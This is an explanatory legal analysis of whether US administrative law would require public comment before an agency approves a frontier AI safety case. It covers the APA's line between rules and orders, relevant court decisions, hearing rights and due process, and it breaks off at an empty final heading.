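# Would approval of a frontier AI safety case legally require public comment?

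## What is a safety case approval, and what would public comment on it mean?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants and railways write them, and a regulator often has to accept the safety case before it grants a license to build or operate. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have discussed using safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The legal question is whether a US agency responsible for approving a safety case would have to ask for public comments first.

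The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets default procedures for federal agencies, probably would not by itself require public comment on the approval of a frontier AI safety case. The APA requires comment for most binding rules, but licensing a single applicant falls into a different category. Congress could still require comment in the statute that creates the approval. And if an agency used one approval to set policy for every developer, a challenger could argue that it had made a rule without following the required procedure. Most of this is conditional because no US statute yet requires approval of frontier models in general.

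### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) works out the proposal for AI in some detail. It cites earlier interest from academics, governments and developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, with assumptions listed under scope, and fills in each part for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account could use.

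The objective in their sketch is that the model pose no unacceptable risk, which they define as a chance of one in ten million or more per year that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They use an "inability argument" to show that the model meets this objective, arguing that it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This argument rests on the claims that experts have identified certain dangerous capabilities as red lines and that the model crosses none of them. The evidence includes a report on how the developer consulted those experts, an evaluation report with the test script attached, a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the model misbehave) and a forecast of how much later enhancements could increase the model's abilities.

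The example also assumes that the developer has left a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model's improvements exceed that margin, the developer must write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues offer the example to illustrate the form of a safety case and do not claim that one like it would be good enough for any real system.

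A safety case differs from a set of test results in two ways. The reader presumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, and the argument has to be about outcomes, so showing that the developer followed a checklist is not enough. A safety case also differs from a safety framework, the kind of company-wide policy that several AI developers have published, because it covers one system in one setting. This matters legally because an approval would be a decision about one product of one company.

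An outsider could dispute any part of the sketch. Someone with no technical training can have a view on the number in the objective, because it is a judgement about how much risk the public should bear. Specialists would have to judge whether the tests were hard enough to prove inability, and they would need the evaluation report and perhaps the script. The test results concern one model, but if the agency accepts a risk threshold from one developer, it will be hard to refuse the same threshold to the next. So if a single approval ever becomes general policy, it will most likely be through the objective.

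A safety case would be difficult for outsiders to scrutinize. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the roots of safety cases in safety engineering, notes that the documents can be long, with separate analyses of the whole system and its components, and that safety engineers treat a safety case as a process that lasts for the life of the system. Buhl and colleagues report a long-standing criticism that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is hard to write and review. They found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. They also concede that a safety case may not be fully public, which makes it difficult for third parties to check whether the regulator is reviewing it properly. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review, explain individual decisions or submit to audits, but they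 do not list public comment as a remedy.

### What approval means, and who requires it now

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before some further step, such as release, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Their model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorize a new drug before a company can sell it. A regime must include both the required testing and the decision to meet this definition. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required some developers to report test results to the government but did not require them to get approval before a release.

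A power to suspend a model after its release is not approval either. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that neither this bill nor the related Great American AI Act draft requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it.

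Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general approval step for frontier models. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts duties on developers of these models but doesn't make them wait for permission. As of August 2026, according to Sexton, US developers could choose whether to submit models for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Department of Commerce. The states have gone further than Congress, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The frontier-safety measures listed in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of federal bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, were all still proposals. On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,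 2026) reported that one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors was still reworking the text.

This could change, since Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and some proposals from members of Congress come close to real approval. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet introduced as a bill, that would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released. An earlier bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers of the largest models to take part in federal testing before deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government also has some power to act without an approval statute. In June 2026 it used an export control directive to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model,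 which Sexton treats as a symptom of having no regular process.

### An example statute

Suppose Congress passes a statute that forbids the release of a frontier model until a federal agency finds its safety case adequate. The statute does not mention comments or hearings. A developer applies for approval of one model, a general-purpose assistant that it wants to offer to anyone with a free account. It files a safety case like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched, and the agency must approve or reject it.

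The agency in this example has to decide this application, and it will probably also want to spell out what "adequate" means for all developers. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of AI approval regimes, Mark and Scher (2025) expect that criteria for certifying models would count as substantive rules, which normally need public comment. The decision on the application is different because licensing decisions count as adjudication, according to *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies agency procedure. The APA prescribes almost no procedure for adjudication unless a statute requires a hearing on the record.

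So the same agency could have to take public comment on its criteria but not on the decision that applies them. People could object to the one-in-ten-million threshold when the agency wrote its criteria, if it wrote any, but they might have no formal opportunity to argue that a particular model was badly tested.

### How notice-and-comment works

Section 553 of title 5 of the US Code sets out the procedure. If the agency wanted to adopt binding criteria for safety cases, it would go through these steps:

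1. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal. The notice has to identify the legal authority for the rule and give either its terms or substance or a description of the subjects and issues involved.
2. Interested persons send in written data, views or arguments. The agency may also let people speak in person, but the APA does not oblige it to. The APA sets no minimum length for the comment period. Mark and Scher put it at 30 to 60 days, and up to 180 for complex rules.
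3. The agency considers the comments and answers the significant ones.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with a concise general statement of its basis and purpose.
5. The rule takes effect, in most cases no sooner than 30 days after publication.

In the third step, the agency must consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court said in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015). Mark and Scher, relying on a general legal website, overstate this duty when they write that an agency must respond to all public comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that, if correct, would give the agency reason to change the rule. For example, the agency would have to answer a letter showing that the fatality threshold rests on an arithmetic error, and a court could set the rule aside if the agency ignored it. The agency would not have to answer each of ten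 thousand form letters against AI. Once it has dealt with the objections, it can adopt a rule that most commenters opposed.

Section 553 also exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, and it lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. Mark and Scher think that AI approval rules might qualify under either exception. Relying on these exceptions as a general plan seems optimistic, since ACUS notes that courts construe them narrowly, and criteria meant to govern every frontier model for years don't seem like an emergency measure.

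The usual objection to public comment is that it takes too long. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days of White House review before the agency can publish a significant proposal and up to 90 more before it can publish the final rule. A 60-day comment period in between brings the total to up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer comments. Sexton observes that frontier models are released on a timescale of months, so a developer that had to wait eight months for each approval might have a successor model ready before the agency decided.

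The eight-month figure does not apply directly to a single application, because the White House review that Mark and Scher describe is for rules. If Congress required comment on each safety case, the direct delay would be the comment period plus the time the agency needed to read and answer the comments. A month or two is still a real delay, but it is far less than eight months, and an agency could run the comment process alongside its own technical review.

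### Comment is only one kind of openness

A public process for AI approvals could mean comment, publication, a hearing or a right to intervene. The law deals with each separately, and an agency can grant one without the others.

Publication means that the agency or the developer makes a document available. In the example, the agency could post the whole safety case on the day it approved the model, which would give the public no chance to affect the decision. An agency could also invite comments on a two-page summary and keep the evaluation report to itself. Commenters could still argue about the risk threshold, but without the report they could say little of use about whether the model had failed the dangerous-capability tests or whether the tests were too easy.

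A formal hearing under the APA resembles a trial. It is held when a statute requires the agency to decide on the record after an opportunity for a hearing. An administrative law judge usually presides, the parties present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and the agency must base its decision on the record they make. Such a hearing often mainly protects the applicant, who can contest a refusal, and may do nothing for the public. Officials also use "hearing" for a meeting where anyone may speak, which is a spoken form of public comment, so a bill that promises a "public hearing" has to be read closely to see which kind it means.

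Intervention makes an outsider a party to someone else's case. A group with expertise in biological weapons might intervene in the developer's application, file its own evidence against the inability argument and question the people who ran the tests. An intervenor has a much stronger position than a commenter, but fewer people qualify, because agencies commonly ask would-be intervenors to show a specific interest in the outcome. Section 555(b) of the APA covers appearances before agencies by "interested persons", but appearing does not by itself make someone a party.

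One of these forms of openness can also limit another. In a rulemaking, anyone may write to the agency about the merits, and the letter is an ordinary comment. In a formal adjudication, the APA prohibits off-the-record communications about the merits, and the agency must put the contents of any that occur on the public record. A statute that gave the developer a trial-type hearing, with no provision for outsiders, could therefore leave the public with less access to the decision-makers than an informal process would. The example statute mentions none of the four forms, so any right an outsider has must come from the APA, another statute or the agency's own regulations.

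## Would approving a safety case be a rule or an order?

Approving one developer's safety case for one model would almost certainly be an order under the APA, and the comment procedure in section 553 applies only to rules. A decision that covers an open group of applicants, such as setting one risk threshold for all of them, would instead be a rule. Some decisions fall in between, such as approving a developer's safety framework for models it has not built yet.

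Section 553 of the APA, which requires public comment, covers only rulemaking, so it is misleading to say, as people sometimes do, that the APA "exempts" adjudication. In court, an agency that skipped comment on an order only has to show that the action was an order, while an agency that skipped comment on a rule has to show that the rule fits one of the narrow exceptions, such as good cause.

### The definitions

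The definitions in section 551 of title 5 would make approval of a safety case under the example statute an order. Paragraph (8) defines "license" to include an agency "approval" or any other form of permission, so a favorable decision would be a license. Under paragraph (9), "licensing" includes granting, denying, renewing, revoking, amending or conditioning a license. Paragraph (6) defines an "order" as a final disposition in "a matter other than rule making but including licensing". Paragraph (7) defines "adjudication" as the process for making an order, so the agency would reach its decision by adjudication.

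But the approval also seems to fit the definition of "rule" in paragraph (4), which is "an agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. The approval has particular applicability because it concerns one model, and future effect because it lets the developer release the model from then on. It also implements the statute.

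Under paragraph (4), rules also include the "approval or prescription for the future" of listed items. Most are economic (rates, wages, prices, corporate structures), but the list also contains "facilities, appliances, services". A group that wanted to comment could argue that an AI assistant offered to the public is a service, so approving it is rulemaking by definition.

The words "but including licensing" are the main answer to both points. Nearly every license has future effect, so if that were enough to make something a rule, Congress would have had no reason to classify licensing under orders. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), compiled soon after the APA became law, acknowledges that the two definitions overlap. It nevertheless lists licensing among the adjudications, with radio broadcasting licenses and airman certificates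 as examples. A radio license approves a service for the future, so the word "services" in paragraph (4) can't turn every approval of a service into a rule.

The manual's examples of rules with "particular applicability" to one named company are the approval of a corporate reorganization and the setting of a single utility's future rates. ACUS thinks Congress added the words "or particular" so that agencies could handle such matters under the relatively flexible procedures for rulemaking.

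Where an approval could fall under either definition, the Department of Justice advised looking at the purpose of the statute and at what the agency has to weigh. A challenger would have some basis for calling the approval a rule, because the manual describes rulemaking as mainly concerned with future policy and a safety case is partly a prediction. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a probability of catastrophe per year. But whether a model failed a dangerous-capability test is a fact about an existing model. The manual treats deciding whether an applicant meets existing criteria as typical adjudication, and that seems to describe the approval better, at least if the agency has already defined "adequate". If it hasn't, it will have to make some policy when it decides the first application. Even then, the manual's entry for licensing has no exception for licenses that involve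 a lot of policy.

### Why the law draws this line

The distinction predates the APA and goes back to two Supreme Court cases about property taxes in Denver, both decided under the Due Process Clause. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Court held that owners of property along particular streets were entitled to a hearing before they had to pay a tax on it. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Court held that a state agency did not have to give owners a hearing when it raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city.

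The tax in *Londoner* depended on facts about each owner's land, which the owner was well placed to dispute. The increase in *Bi-Metallic* applied to everyone in the city, regardless of any single owner's circumstances. The Court thought people who objected to such a measure had to rely on their political power over the officials responsible.

Both cases were about hearings for the people who had to pay. In the AI example, the nearest equivalent is the developer, who might lose the chance to sell its model. Neither case gives the rest of the public a constitutional right to comment on somebody else's license. Congress created the right to notice and comment by statute, for decisions like the one in *Bi-Metallic*, which affect too many people for each to have a hearing.

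### Phone numbers and elephants

Courts look mostly at whom a decision binds and what kind of facts it depends on, and much less at what the agency calls it. Two 2017 decisions of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency actions, illustrate this.

The D.C. Circuit's *Neustar, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017) was about who should run the database that lets people keep their phone numbers when they change carriers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced the administrator, Neustar, with a competitor, Telcordia. Administrators had to be neutral, and Telcordia belonged to Ericsson, which sells equipment to phone companies. So the FCC attached conditions, including a voting trust to limit Ericsson's influence over Telcordia's board, a code of conduct and regular neutrality audits. Neustar argued that the FCC had made a rule without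 following section 553.

The court disagreed and called the selection an informal adjudication. The FCC had applied existing rules to two bidders, and the result depended on detailed facts about them. Neustar objected that adjudications are supposed to have retroactive effect and that this decision affected only the future. The court rejected that argument because agencies regularly grant licenses and authorizations that affect future rights, and none of its precedents required rulemaking for all of them. It also held that a decision doesn't become a rule just because it has some side effects on other companies or because the agency asked the public for its views.

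An AI regulator could therefore publish a summary of each safety case and invite comments without turning its approvals into rules.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Safari Club International v. Zinke* (2017). A Fish and Wildlife Service regulation let hunters import trophies from African elephants only if the Service found that the killing would enhance the survival of the species. In 2014 and 2015 the Service announced that it could not make this finding for Zimbabwe, mostly because it had no good recent data, so nobody could import trophies from elephants hunted there. The Service argued that these findings were adjudications because they only applied a standard already in the regulation.

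The court held that they were rules because they covered every potential import from Zimbabwe and settled no dispute between particular parties. The Service had not made them while deciding anyone's permit application, and they committed it in advance to refusing a whole category of applications. They were rules even though the Service had merely applied an existing standard, because the definition of a rule includes statements that implement or interpret law.

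*Neustar* and *Safari Club* are consistent with each other. Two of the three judges who decided *Neustar* also sat on *Safari Club* seven months later, and the *Safari Club* opinion cites *Neustar*. The FCC had applicants before it and considered facts about them, whereas the Service had no applicant and considered facts about a country, such as the size of its elephant population, that were the same for every hunter. However, the Service never argued that its findings were "licensing", so the court did not have to decide whether that word could cover them. The argument would probably have failed, because the findings neither granted nor refused anyone a license.

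The hunters' victory did little for public comment. In March 2018, the Service withdrew more than twenty findings of this kind, again without taking public comment, and said it would make future ones one permit at a time. Conservation groups sued, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the change in *Friends of Animals v. Bernhardt* (2020). An agency normally has to take comment before it repeals a rule, but the court saw no reason to require this for findings that had never lawfully become rules. It also said that agencies have "virtually unlimited discretion" over which procedure to use, unless the statute they are carrying out restricts the choice.

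The new permits often repeated language from the withdrawn findings. The D.C. Circuit did not think this left the old findings in effect, since the Service was free to use information in its files, but it said someone could still sue on the theory that findings in individual permits were really rules. So an agency can't issue a standalone general finding without public comment, but it can often reach much the same result through individual decisions. The Supreme Court has broadly allowed this kind of policymaking since its *Chenery* decision of 1947.

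### FAA special conditions

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sometimes writes a rule for a single product. Before a company can build aircraft to a new design, the FAA must certify that the design meets the agency's airworthiness standards. If the design has a "novel or unusual" feature that those standards do not adequately cover, the FAA sets special conditions for it under section 21.16 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. These contain whatever safety standards the FAA thinks necessary to make the design as safe as the ordinary regulations would. Section 11.19 defines a special condition as a regulation that applies to a particular aircraft design. In 2007, for example, the FAA issued special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787.

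The FAA makes two decisions about a novel aircraft. It sets a standard for the design, such as how safe a new kind of battery has to be, which it treats as a rule. It also decides whether the design meets that standard, such as whether Boeing's battery is safe enough, which is licensing.

The FAA usually publishes proposed special conditions for comment, although its regulations say that the APA doesn't require this for rules of particular applicability. That reading of the APA is doubtful, since the definition of a rule expressly includes statements of particular applicability. But section 553 lets an agency skip the notice in the Federal Register if it names the people subject to the rule and they are served with the proposal or otherwise know about it. An agency making a rule for one AI developer could send the proposal to that developer and arguably never tell anyone else. So even if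 a court decided that a single approval was a rule, the public might not get a useful chance to comment.

This matters for AI because Mark and Scher suggest FAA certification as a template for controlling training, the release of model weights and access to models. Many features of each new frontier model could count as "novel or unusual". If Congress copied the FAA's whole system, including its practice of taking comment on special conditions, the public might be able to comment on the standards for most individual models. That opportunity would come from Congress's choice to copy the system, since the APA does not require an agency to write a separate standard for each product.

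### Five decisions an AI agency might make

If the agency approves the general-purpose assistant from the example and decides nothing else, the approval is an order. The closest precedent is *National Biodiesel Board v. EPA* (2016), which the D.C. Circuit discussed in *Safari Club*. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved an association of Argentine biofuel producers' plan for complying with its rules. The court called this "a straightforward instance of adjudication" because the approval covered only that association and anyone else would have to apply separately. A safety case similarly explains how one applicant will meet a standard. The approval would be an order even though other developers would no doubt study it for hints about what the agency accepts, since similar side effects did not make the decision in *Neustar* a rule.

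Adding conditions would not change the result. For example, the agency might require the developer to repeat the dangerous-capability tests every three months and withdraw the model if it fails one. The definition of licensing includes "conditioning" a license, and the FCC's conditions on Telcordia even covered the composition of its board. The agency would have a weaker argument if it wrote a condition that other developers also had to follow, because it would be imposing a new obligation on developers that had no application or license to condition.

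Approval of a developer's framework for future models is harder to classify. The developer would ask the agency to approve its testing procedure, so that it could release any model that passes without applying again. The approval would bind only one company, which suggests an order, and the biofuel plan also governed conduct that had not happened yet. But because the models don't exist yet, the agency would have no test results to examine. It would be judging whether a method is good enough in general, which is closer to policy, and the Department of Justice wrote in 1947 that regulating the future conduct of even a single person can be rulemaking. A court would probably still call the approval an order, since it is a permission that one company applied for, and permissions are licenses. The agency's position would be stronger if it limited the approval to a fixed period and to models similar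 to ones it has already seen, and weaker if it announced that any developer who adopted the same framework could release models too.

An announcement that cleared a whole class of models would probably be a rule. Suppose the agency declared that any model trained with less than a certain amount of computing power is safe to release. The declaration would cover even companies that do not exist yet, and the agency would not have examined any particular applicant. In *Safari Club*, the D.C. Circuit said that it would have been an entirely different situation if the Environmental Protection Agency had issued a press release that bound it to approve all future applications from Argentine producers. Calling the clearance a "general license" would not change this, because the same court held in 2005 that the Army Corps of Engineers was making rules when it issued nationwide permits for dredging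 and filling.

Some classes are closed, however. If the developer applies for approval of its assistant and three smaller versions, the agency is still deciding about one company's products based on evidence about those products. The approval looks like one license, or four, and nothing in the cases suggests that the number of models matters by itself.

The last decision is most clearly a rule. If the agency announces that every applicant must show a risk below one in ten million per year, the threshold binds all future applicants, and the agency can't derive it from the facts of any one model. The agency would have to take public comment unless an exception applied. Consulting the AI companies informally would not be a substitute. In *Safari Club*, the Service had received material from hunting and conservation groups before it made its final finding for 2014, and it argued that skipping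 notice and comment under section 553 had therefore done no harm. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument because the Service had never invited public comment.

The agency might try to avoid the comment requirement by introducing the threshold in its first approval and then relying on that approval as precedent, or by calling the threshold guidance. Each approach raises separate legal questions. But a stand-alone announcement that binds the agency and all future applicants is a rule, regardless of what the agency calls it.

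### Mark and Scher's exemption

Mark and Scher argue that an AI regulator bound by the normal procedures would be too slow. They want Congress to make exceptions for approval regimes to the APA, the White House review of significant rules, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which the White House budget office has to clear standard questions that an agency puts to ten or more people.

For single approvals, an exemption from notice-and-comment would change almost nothing, because the agency would not owe anyone a comment period anyway. But an exemption from the whole APA, rather than only section 553, would also remove the requirement to notify applicants promptly of a denial, the procedural protections for license holders in section 558, and the APA's provisions on court review. Developers have the most obvious use for these, so an exemption meant to speed up approvals could leave an applicant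 worse off if the agency denied its application. An exemption from the APA would not cancel a comment requirement that Congress had put in another statute.

The Paperwork Reduction Act is the part of the proposal most likely to affect individual applications, since a standard application form would probably need clearance. The agency would need clearance for the form and any later changes to it, but not for each application.

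The exemption would matter a great deal for the rules behind the approvals. Mark and Scher are right that criteria for certifying models would probably be substantive rules. But they describe the test as one of "general applicability" and support it with two Minnesota state cases. In one, the court held that criteria for a specific site were not a rule because they did not apply generally. The federal definition also covers statements of particular applicability, so that case is a poor guide to whether a federal agency could write criteria for one model without making a rule.

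Under the exemption, the public would lose its chance to dispute the risk threshold. The agency could decide how much risk was acceptable, and then which models met that standard, without hearing from anyone except the developers.

Dropping public comment would save only a modest amount of time, because White House review accounts for most of the eight-month delay described earlier. Mark and Scher say clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act can take up to 208 days, but that total omits the budget office's final review, which brings the steps they list to 268 days. Congress could therefore get most of the speed Mark and Scher want by dropping the White House review and the paperwork clearance while keeping public comment. Answering the comments would take more time, but Mark and Scher stress that the agency must research and justify its criteria well enough to survive a court challenge,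 and dealing with serious objections is part of that work.

The worry that criteria will go out of date is reasonable, because an agency that needed a new rule for every change in testing methods would fall behind. It could avoid some of this by putting only the risk threshold in the rule and letting each safety case argue for its own tests, which is roughly what safety cases are for. Congress could also let the agency put urgent changes into force at once and take comments afterwards, as the FAA sometimes does with special conditions. This would work better for tightening the criteria than for relaxing them, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back if the comments reveal a mistake.

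## What procedure must an agency follow when it decides a single application?

If the statute doesn't mention procedure, an agency deciding a single application only has to decide within a reasonable time and, if it refuses, briefly tell the applicant why. It does not have to announce the application or ask anyone else for their views. It must hold a trial-type hearing only if the wording of the statute requires one, and the parties to that hearing are the developer and anyone else the agency admits.

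### Formal adjudication

Section 554(a) of the Administrative Procedure Act generally applies when a statute requires an agency to decide a case "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Sections 556 and 557 then govern the hearing.

Parts of this procedure would suit a safety case well. Whoever asks for an order has the burden of proof, so the developer would have to show that its model is safe enough. The agency must also give findings and reasons on every material issue in the record. If a party argued that the dangerous-capability tests were too easy, the agency would have to address that argument before approving the model.

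The proceeding on a developer's first application would be less like a trial, because the APA has had lighter rules for "initial licenses" since 1946. The agency can take all the evidence in writing if that doesn't prejudice a party. It also doesn't have to separate the staff who investigate from the staff who decide, so engineers who tested the model could advise on whether to approve it.

Section 554(a) exempts six kinds of proceeding, and two of the exemptions might cover an AI approval even if Congress had used the trigger words. One covers decisions that rest "solely on inspections, tests, or elections". It might apply if the statute required the agency to approve any model that scored below a fixed mark on a fixed set of tests. It probably would not apply to a safety case like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched, because the agency would also have to judge an argument and a forecast.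 The other exemption covers military and foreign affairs functions, and seems unlikely to apply to a civilian agency that licenses a consumer product.

### What a bare "hearing" means

Congress often writes "hearing" or "public hearing" without adding "on the record". The Clean Water Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to offer an "opportunity for public hearing" before it issues a permit to discharge into a river or bay. In *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978), an environmental group challenged the EPA's decision to let the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire release heated water. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that "public hearing" meant a formal hearing, because it presumed that Congress wants an adjudicatory hearing to be on the record unless the statute indicates otherwise. Two other appeals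 courts had reached the same result in 1977, and the EPA wrote formal hearings into its permit regulations.

The presumption weakened after the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administers. In *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1989), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the hearings that the EPA offered to operators of hazardous-waste sites when it ordered them to investigate or clean up a leak. An operator could submit written arguments, speak at the hearing and bring technical advisers. Nobody could cross-examine witnesses, and an EPA lawyer with no previous connection to the case presided. The court held that this procedure could count as a "public hearing" and that it would no longer presume anything from the word "hearing" alone. It accepted the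 EPA's explanation that most disputes would be about technical matters or policy, which watching a witness under cross-examination does little to resolve.

The same is true of much, though perhaps not all, of a safety case. If the developer's own staff ran the tests, it could matter a good deal whether they told the truth about how hard they had tried to make the model fail.

In 2000 the EPA dropped formal hearings for water permits too. The owner of a Massachusetts power station sought a formal hearing after the EPA refused to relax the station's limits on discharging warm water, but the First Circuit upheld the change in *Dominion Energy Brayton Point, LLC v. Johnson* (2006). The court reasoned that in *Seacoast* it had only chosen the best reading of an unclear phrase, so the EPA was free to choose another reasonable one. According to Lewis & Clark Law School's *Administrative Procedure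 & Practice*, one of the 1977 decisions, the Ninth Circuit's *Marathon Oil*, formally remains in effect.

Outsiders relied on the formal procedure in *Seacoast*, and the applicant relied on it in *Dominion*. A formal hearing can help either, as long as they are parties.

Both *Chemical Waste* and *Dominion* depended on *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Loper Bright* (2024). Mark and Scher discuss *Loper Bright* as a limit on what an AI agency could regulate, but it also affects procedure. The Court said it was not reopening earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions, so the EPA's hearing rules are probably safe. But a court would have to decide for itself what "hearing" means in a new AI statute. Jordan had already complained in *Chevron and Hearing Rights* (2009) that courts had applied *Chevron* to this question "without thorough analysis".

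Courts could therefore revive the *Seacoast* presumption. The First Circuit said in *Dominion* that it did not "disparage the soundness" of the earlier reasoning, and the Justice Department took a similar view of hearings in adjudication in its 1947 manual. The text of section 554(a) weighs against the presumption, because it applies only when a statute requires a decision on the record. ACUS also cites *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), where the Supreme Court insisted on similar statutory language before requiring a formal hearing in a rulemaking. Most courts would probably still let an agency hold an informal hearing on a technical license, but Congress would take a risk by leaving the question open.

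### What informal adjudication requires

Without a formal hearing, the developer and the public can rely only on sections 555 and 558 of the APA, whose provisions mostly benefit the developer.

Section 555(b) helps outsiders the most, by letting an interested person appear before an agency on any issue in a proceeding, "so far as the orderly conduct of public business permits". A biosecurity group that had heard about the application could send the agency a critique of the inability argument and ask to discuss it. But this section doesn't require the agency to publicize the application, show the group the safety case or answer the critique.

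Section 555(e) requires an agency that denies a written request to give prompt notice and briefly state its grounds. This mainly helps a developer whose application fails. The section does not require the agency to explain why it approved a model, although that is the decision outsiders would most want explained. Outsiders could make limited use of the section by submitting their own requests. If they asked in writing for a public meeting about the model, for example, the agency would normally have to give a short reason for refusing.

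Section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code requires an agency deciding a license application to finish its proceedings within a reasonable time, with "due regard" for the rights of interested parties and "adversely affected persons". The second phrase could include outsiders, but the section only requires the agency to complete proceedings that other laws call for, and doesn't create any new ones for outsiders.

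The rest of section 558(c) protects companies that already have a license. Before the agency starts proceedings to revoke an approval, it must give the developer written notice of the problem and a chance to fix it. The agency can skip this step if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A model that had started to help people build weapons would surely justify skipping it.

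A developer that applies for renewal on time also keeps its license until the agency decides. This weakens Mark and Scher's suggestion that licenses lapse unless renewed, so that no developer acquires an indefinite entitlement. If the agency took eight months to decide, the model could stay on the market throughout, even if the public objected. Congress could change this rule for AI, but section 559 of the APA requires a later statute to do so expressly.

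### Why a court can't add a comment period

The Supreme Court has told judges not to add procedures of their own, such as public comment. This applies even if a judge thinks the public should have a say about a model that hundreds of millions of people will use.

The D.C. Circuit overturned a rule about nuclear waste because it thought the agency's procedures were inadequate, even though the agency had taken comments and held a hearing. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), holding that agencies may offer more procedure than section 553 requires, but courts generally may not force them to.

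The Court applied the same reasoning to informal adjudication in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corp.* (1990). A federal agency that insures pensions had ordered LTV, a bankrupt steel company, to take back responsibility for pension plans with a shortfall of roughly $2 billion. An appeals court faulted the agency for not showing LTV the material behind its decision or giving the company an adequate chance to respond. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to do either, because section 555 lists the minimum requirements for informal adjudication and does not include these.

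LTV was the company that would have to pay. If the APA did not entitle even LTV to see the evidence and respond, a member of the public probably could not claim a right to comment on another company's safety case.

### Due process

*Vermont Yankee* still lets courts enforce procedures that the Constitution requires. Mark and Scher discuss due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies to the states. The Fifth Amendment applies to federal agencies, but the test is similar. If the government deprives someone of liberty or property, a court weighs the importance of what the person loses, the risk of a mistake, and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

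The developer must first have a protected interest in the approval. *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement", so hoping for an approval is not enough. A first-time applicant has a weak claim if the statute provides that the agency "may" approve an adequate safety case, and a much stronger one if it provides that the agency "shall" do so.

A developer has stronger procedural rights once the agency has approved its model. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. An AI agency would similarly have to hear the developer before revoking an approval, except in an emergency. The Court has allowed officials to seize spoiled food before holding a hearing, and Mark and Scher reasonably expect courts to treat a dangerous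 model the same way.

Outsiders would rarely get past the first step. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government decided to stop Medicare and Medicaid payments to a nursing home, so many residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing, because the decision was about the home and affected them only indirectly. People who fear that a model will help someone start a pandemic have an even weaker claim, because they share the risk with everyone else and the harm would come from whoever misused the model.

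### If releasing a model counts as speech

The developer would get further protection if a court treated releasing a model as speech. A license requirement would then be a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms and the text that people produce with a model, but probably not the model's weights. In case a court disagrees, they advise Congress to include four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

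The fourth safeguard fits poorly with a safety case, which puts the burden on the developer. The second safeguard could limit public comment. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago film-licensing scheme partly because the city could take 50 to 57 days before it had to go to court. A 60-day comment period alone would take longer. Judges might allow more time to review a frontier model than to review a film, but a comment requirement would at least need a short, fixed deadline.

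These limits would be looser if the agency's standards had nothing to do with the content of speech. Even then, some safeguards would apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court required adequate standards and effective court review for permits to hold events in a park. Mark and Scher therefore go a bit too far when they say that content-neutral standards would make procedural safeguards unnecessary.

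### Three versions of the example statute

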